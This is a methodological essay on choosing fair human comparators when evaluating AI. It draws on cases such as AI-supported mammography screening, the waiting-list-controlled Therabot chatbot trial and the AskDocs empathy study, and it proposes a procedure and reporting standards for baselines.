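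A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is a good example of a comparison with standard practice. Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening by radiologists with AI support (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, The Lancet, 2026). Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

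The ratio of the two detection rates is only 1.1, but it is more useful to a health service than most of the large ratios in AI research because the radiologists were doing their normal job, with real patients, in the system that the AI would change. The result doesn't show that AI without radiologists would do better, and it may not apply in a country where one radiologist reads each scan.

Weak comparators can be useful early in a treatment's development. The NIH panel points out that a very strong comparator at that stage can lead researchers to abandon a promising treatment. Later, when health services are deciding what to adopt, a weak comparator is the greater danger because it can make a useless treatment look good. By this reasoning, the AskDocs study was a sensible first test in 2023 but would be a poor reason for a clinic to buy a chatbot now.

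### Waiting lists and the Therabot trial

Some of the best evidence that comparators change results comes from psychotherapy. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, pooled 333 randomised trials with 41,480 participants. Some trials compared therapy with usual care, and others with a waiting list, whose members get the therapy after the trial. The standardised mean difference in favour of therapy was 0.63 against usual care and 0.95 against a waiting list, so therapy looked 1.5 times as effective against the weaker comparator.

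The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the trials, such as the type of therapy and the way patients were recruited. People in therapy seem to have improved by about the same amount in both kinds of trial. The control groups differed more, improving by 0.64 SDs with usual care and 0.37 SDs on a waiting list.

Being on a waiting list may even be worse than getting no treatment. Freedland and colleagues cite reviews of treatments for depression and social anxiety in which people assigned to no treatment improved more than people assigned to wait. One possible reason is that people waiting for help put off making changes until it arrives.

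The gap looks wider for therapy delivered by computer. *Is computerised CBT really helpful for adult depression?*, a 2013 meta-analysis of computerised cognitive behavioural therapy, found an SMD of 0.63 against waiting lists but only 0.23 against usual treatment. Usual treatment isn't a strong comparator either. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* describes an earlier review in which therapy had the smallest effects when the control group also got an active treatment.

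These findings matter for Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used the chatbot, while 104 people with the same conditions had no access. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025) reports that the researchers recruited participants through adverts on Meta's platforms and put the control group on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety.

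The 51% figure compares users with themselves before the trial, so it includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. Researchers can subtract that improvement by comparing users with people on the waiting list. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, confirms that users improved more than the people who waited.

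But the researchers also compared Therabot with human therapists. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, called the improvements "comparable to what is reported for traditional outpatient therapy". The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so this is an external comparison. ICH calls comparisons with general medical knowledge "particularly treacherous" because general impressions are so often wrong. The claim that users bonded with Therabot as strongly as patients bond with therapists has the same weakness.

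If Therabot's lead over the waiting list shrank by the same proportion as in the two meta-analyses, between 37% and 66% of it would remain against usual care. This is a rough guide, since those trials tested other treatments. Many people can't get usual care, though. Jacobson says that the US has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The trial is encouraging for people who would otherwise get no help, but the waiting list may exaggerate the benefit even for them.

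Other researchers have used stronger comparators. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* compared an AI therapy tool with digital workbooks. The AI group engaged more, but the groups showed no significant overall difference in symptoms. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a pilot trial that compared a therapy chatbot with a general chatbot based on GPT-4o and with a group that only filled in questionnaires. The first comparison tests whether the therapy chatbot's special training adds anything, and the second tests whether the chatbot has any effect.

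Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, designed the direct test that the Therabot trial lacked. Their 263 participants received written feedback from a human or an AI, and the researchers told them, sometimes falsely, which had written it. This design can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. However, a psychologist reviewed the AI's feedback before participants saw it, so the study compares human feedback with that of a supervised AI.

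### When researchers have a stake in the result

Sponsors often have an interest in one of the two treatments in a trial. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Drug companies sponsored 33 of the reports, and about 90% of the sponsored results favoured the sponsor's own drug. As the title suggests, the results couldn't all be right. The reviewers identified choices about doses, patients, statistics and wording as possible sources of bias.

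AI companies also test their own products. Microsoft chose the doctors and the rules for the study in which its system was four times as accurate as the doctors. But a stake in the result doesn't always lead to a weak baseline. In the Boston clinic study, Google's AMIE was compared with clinicians who, unlike AMIE, could examine the patients and read their records.

### A procedure for choosing the baseline

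*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines competing definitions of artificial general intelligence, criticises definitions that compare AI with "humans" without saying which humans. Anyone can claim that an AI meets such a definition by quietly picking a favourable comparison group. The steps below should make that harder.

1. State the claim in one sentence, and decide whether it concerns current alternatives, human ability or human norms.
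2. Name the people or service that the AI would replace, or the people it is supposed to match. "Doctors" is too vague, but "the nurses who answer this clinic's messages" is clear enough.
3. Choose the comparator from that group, at random if possible.
4. Add a second, stronger comparator, such as specialists or the same people with more time and better pay.
5. Give both sides the working conditions that the claim assumes, and report any differences that remain.
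6. Register these choices before collecting data, together with the AI's version and instructions, the main measure, any pass mark and any margin for "as good as".
7. Publish both scores, the spread among the people tested, and the difference with its interval beside any ratio.
8. Name the comparator in the headline.

Some of these steps rest on good evidence. The therapy trials and persuasion experiments show that the comparator changes the result, and slowing the AI to human speed showed that working conditions also change it. The case for publishing both scores is arithmetic, since readers cannot recover the scores or their difference from a ratio alone.

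The case for matching the comparator to the claim rests more on logic than on evidence. ICH and the NIH panel both recommend it, but only as expert opinion. No experiment has compared research teams that followed this rule with teams that didn't.

Adding a second, stronger comparator is the most debatable step, because a claim about current alternatives doesn't strictly need one. Similarly, the NIH panel says that trials comparing two treatments don't also need an untreated group. A stronger comparator is still worth including, mainly because readers will take a result about volunteers as a result about doctors, whatever the paper says. It also helps show whether the test can detect skill. If specialists score no higher than volunteers, the test may be flawed, and researchers should check it before claiming that the AI outperforms specialists.

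The evidence for registering the comparator in advance is indirect. The antipsychotic trials suggest that results tend to favour sponsors, but they don't show that registration would have prevented this. Registration at least lets readers see whether the researchers changed the comparator or the pass mark after seeing the data. The NIH panel recommends that researchers also disclose which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.

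Naming the comparator in the headline is also a judgement. A journalist who reads "volunteer doctors on a forum" has to remove words to get to "doctors". Newspapers can still write careless headlines, as the coverage of GPT-4's debates showed.

### What could the AskDocs study have claimed?

People usually cite the AskDocs study as evidence that chatbots are more empathetic than doctors. The procedure splits that claim into several narrower ones, each of which needs a different study. In the table, X and Y stand for results that researchers would have to collect.

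| Claim | Comparator | Conditions | Permitted headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot sounds kinder than the replies forum users get | Volunteer doctors on AskDocs | Replies exactly as posted | "Raters found 45% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, and 5% of volunteer doctors' forum replies" |
| A chatbot sounds kinder than a clinic's own staff | The staff who answer its messages | Usual workload, with access to records; the clinic's patients as raters | "Patients found X% of chatbot replies empathetic, and Y% of their clinic's replies" |
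| A chatbot can write as kindly as skilled doctors | Doctors whom patients rate highly for communication | Paid time, instructions to show empathy, several drafts allowed | "Chatbot scores X for empathy; doctors asked to write kindly score Y" |
| A chatbot offers more sympathy than doctors usually do | A random sample of doctors' messages to patients | Messages written before the study, with identifying details removed | "Chatbot expresses sympathy in X% of replies; doctors do so in Y% of ordinary messages" |
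| A chatbot's replies leave patients less distressed | Patients who get the clinic's usual replies | Random assignment, with follow-up weeks later | "Patients with chatbot replies score X for distress; patients with usual replies score Y" |

Only the first headline fits Ayers and colleagues' data, and it still needs a note that the raters were health professionals. The Japanese study of intensive-care specialists comes close to the third row, and in that study the doctors and GPT-5 were almost level. The study of Chinese oncologists used the right kind of messages for the second row, but the patients who rated them weren't the ones who had received them.

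A good second comparator for the first row would be the same AskDocs volunteers, paid for their time and asked to write kindly. Because the doctors would be the same, any improvement would show how much of the original gap came from the conditions they worked under.

### Measuring AI against the whole world

Romero and colleagues propose replacing these separate baselines with a common scale that measures AI against the entire world population. They take questions from existing tests, rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, and estimate what share of all living people would answer it correctly. In one of their examples, 19% of 15-year-olds in an international test correctly answered a school maths question about walking speed. They give a language model the question, that percentage and a description of the students, and use it to estimate the success rate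 for the whole world.

The estimated success rate, p, determines the question's level, L:

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, one person in ten can answer a level-1 question and one in a hundred can answer a level-2 question. The researchers found that a single base doesn't fit every ability. For example, they estimated a base of about 32 for handling large volumes of material and 1.6 for comprehension. If these estimates are right, about one person in 1,000 could answer a level-2 question on the first scale, compared with about four in ten on the second. Without separate bases, an AI that reached level 2 on both scales would seem equally impressive on each.

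The weak point of this method is the language model's guess. The researchers couldn't check it directly because nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity on these questions. Instead, they gave models one subgroup's success rate and asked them to estimate the full sample's rate, which the researchers already knew. On reasoning puzzles, the models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points when the subgroup's rate was used unchanged.

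On TIMSS, an international test of school maths and science, the models did worse. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates, compared with 0.83 for the unchanged subgroup rates, so it would have been better not to use a language model at all. The models' estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 for a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries and close to zero for a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland and Egypt. This is a serious flaw in a method meant to represent the whole world. Romero and colleagues expect better models and training data to reduce it, and they may be right, since they used models from 2025.

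A world baseline also includes babies and people with dementia, which the researchers admit could make "human level" easier to reach. Burnell and colleagues propose sampling educated adults, which would avoid this. They also want participants to have the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI, so their proposal relies on new human data instead of a model's estimates.

Either scale would help with broad claims about human ability, such as how rare a level of reasoning is. A clinic couldn't use either one to decide whether to use a chatbot, because its patients don't get replies from a random member of the public. The world scale also isn't much use yet for persuasion or empathy, because it is based on school and reasoning tests, and its scale for understanding other people had too few hard questions to calibrate properly.

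### Testing people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to comparing AI with humans at all. They argue that tests of AI working alone push developers to build systems that replace people, and that researchers should measure what people and AI achieve together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) made a similar proposal, called "centaur evaluations", in another paper titled *Position*.

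For a first test, Kulveit and colleagues suggest comparing four conditions on real software problems: a programmer alone, an AI alone, a programmer and an AI working at the same time, and the two working in turn. Researchers would measure how many problems each person, AI or pair solved and how long they took. They would also check whether people knew when to overrule the AI, and whether people worked better on their own after using it.

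Separate tests of people and AI probably can't predict how they will do together. The doctors who used GPT-4 for diagnosis and the members of the public who asked chatbots about symptoms both did much worse than the AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues also cite research in which people did worse with a more accurate AI because its errors were harder for them to predict.

Studies of human-AI teams still have to choose a baseline, because the results depend on who the programmers are and also on how well they use AI. These studies must also isolate what the AI contributed, which the Japanese study of revised drafts couldn't do.

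Kulveit and colleagues want to keep tests of AI alone, which they say answer a different question. They propose screening systems with cheap solo tests, then testing them with simulated users, and finally testing those close to release with real people. They warn that simulated users probably don't show enough of people's biases, tiredness and emotions, so the last stage has to involve real people.

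The right test depends on how people will use the system. The Swedish mammography trial tested radiologists with AI because the screening programme would use the two together. A company that plans to let a chatbot answer patients without supervision needs to know how well the chatbot performs alone.

### Fixed standards and outcomes

A third proposal is to set a standard that the AI has to meet, without a human comparator. A regulator could require a medical chatbot to direct at least 99% of people with signs of a heart attack to emergency care, regardless of how often doctors do so. Such a standard doesn't become easier to meet if researchers recruit tired doctors. It also guards against assuming that an AI must be good because it outperformed people who did badly, a mistake that headline ratios encourage.

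Somebody still has to choose the number that sets the standard. If they base it on what good doctors achieve, it is still a human baseline, but nobody has reported how it was measured. A high standard can also do harm by blocking a chatbot that falls short of it but is much better than what patients have now. ICH makes a related point about drugs, that a less effective treatment can still be useful if it is safer.

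Outcomes such as symptoms, missed cancers or money raised are often better measures than raters' opinions, because they are closer to what people care about. But they still need a control group. Without one, Therabot's 51% could be partly or even mostly natural recovery. The control group doesn't have to include human competitors. In the study of people seeking medical advice at home, the control group used whatever they normally would, which for many would be a search engine.

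Fixed standards are therefore most useful for deciding whether a system is safe enough to use at all. Comparisons are better for deciding whether it would improve on what people already have, so a hospital may well need both.

### What reporting checklists ask for

Medical journals use checklists to make researchers report how they ran a study. Gringras and Salahshoor list several for AI, including CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, TRIPOD-LLM for prediction models, DECIDE-AI for early tests of decision support and STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy. They say that none of these covers the most common kind of study, in which researchers try out an existing model on a practical task. Their 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, is meant to fill this gap by having researchers report which model they tested and how they set it up.

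CHART, a 2025 checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice, is closer in scope to studies like AskDocs. Researchers following it should define the standard they used to judge the chatbot's answers. Those following STARD, the older checklist that STARD-AI extends, should likewise describe their reference standard and explain why they chose it. This is useful, but a reference standard is the answer key, such as a biopsy result, and not the comparator. A study can describe its biopsies fully without reporting whether the doctors were allowed to look anything up.

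*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for AI companies' reports on chemical and biological risks, asks directly about human baselines. A company should report:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how it recruited them
- how they scored, and how their test differed from the AI's
- their testing conditions, including what resources they could use
- if there was no human baseline, why one was unsuitable or impractical, and what reference point it used instead, such as expert judgement

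These items would suit almost any comparison between AI and people, and reporting them would improve on current practice. *HumanVQA* audited image-question benchmarks and found that 47 of the 49 reports with a human baseline gave a numerical score, but only one gave the resolution of the screen that people used, which could matter a lot when the task is to spot a small detail. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found similar problems elsewhere, including small convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and missing measures of uncertainty. That review also provides a checklist for human baselines.

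### The cost of expert baselines

Many researchers use weak baselines because strong ones are expensive. In the persuasion experiments, professional canvassers cost £140 an hour, while random laypeople cost £12. Paying 56 elite debaters £30 an hour for eight hours of research would have cost £13,440, not including the conversations themselves.

A stronger comparator also needs a larger study, because the AI's lead over it is likely to be smaller. If the spread of scores stays the same, the number of participants needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of that lead. The AI led random laypeople by 8.2 points and elite debaters by 4.6, so detecting its lead over the debaters takes about 3.2 times as many participants ((8.2/4.6)²).

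However, a baseline's price is a poor guide to its strength. People selected through a tournament provided a baseline as strong as the canvassers' at a much lower hourly rate, although the tournament took 9,475 conversations.

When experts' performance varies a lot, researchers can make better use of a small budget by testing many experts on a few tasks each instead of a few experts on many tasks, although a larger group is harder to recruit.

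Researchers can also save money by sharing platforms and data. Kulveit and colleagues suggest common platforms for tests with human participants, and point out that drug companies already pay specialist firms to recruit patients quickly. Researchers could also publish their human scores for others to reuse. A reused baseline is an external control, with the weaknesses that ICH describes, so later teams would need to use the same tasks, instructions and scoring. They would also need to check that the new model's training data didn't include the tasks and answers.
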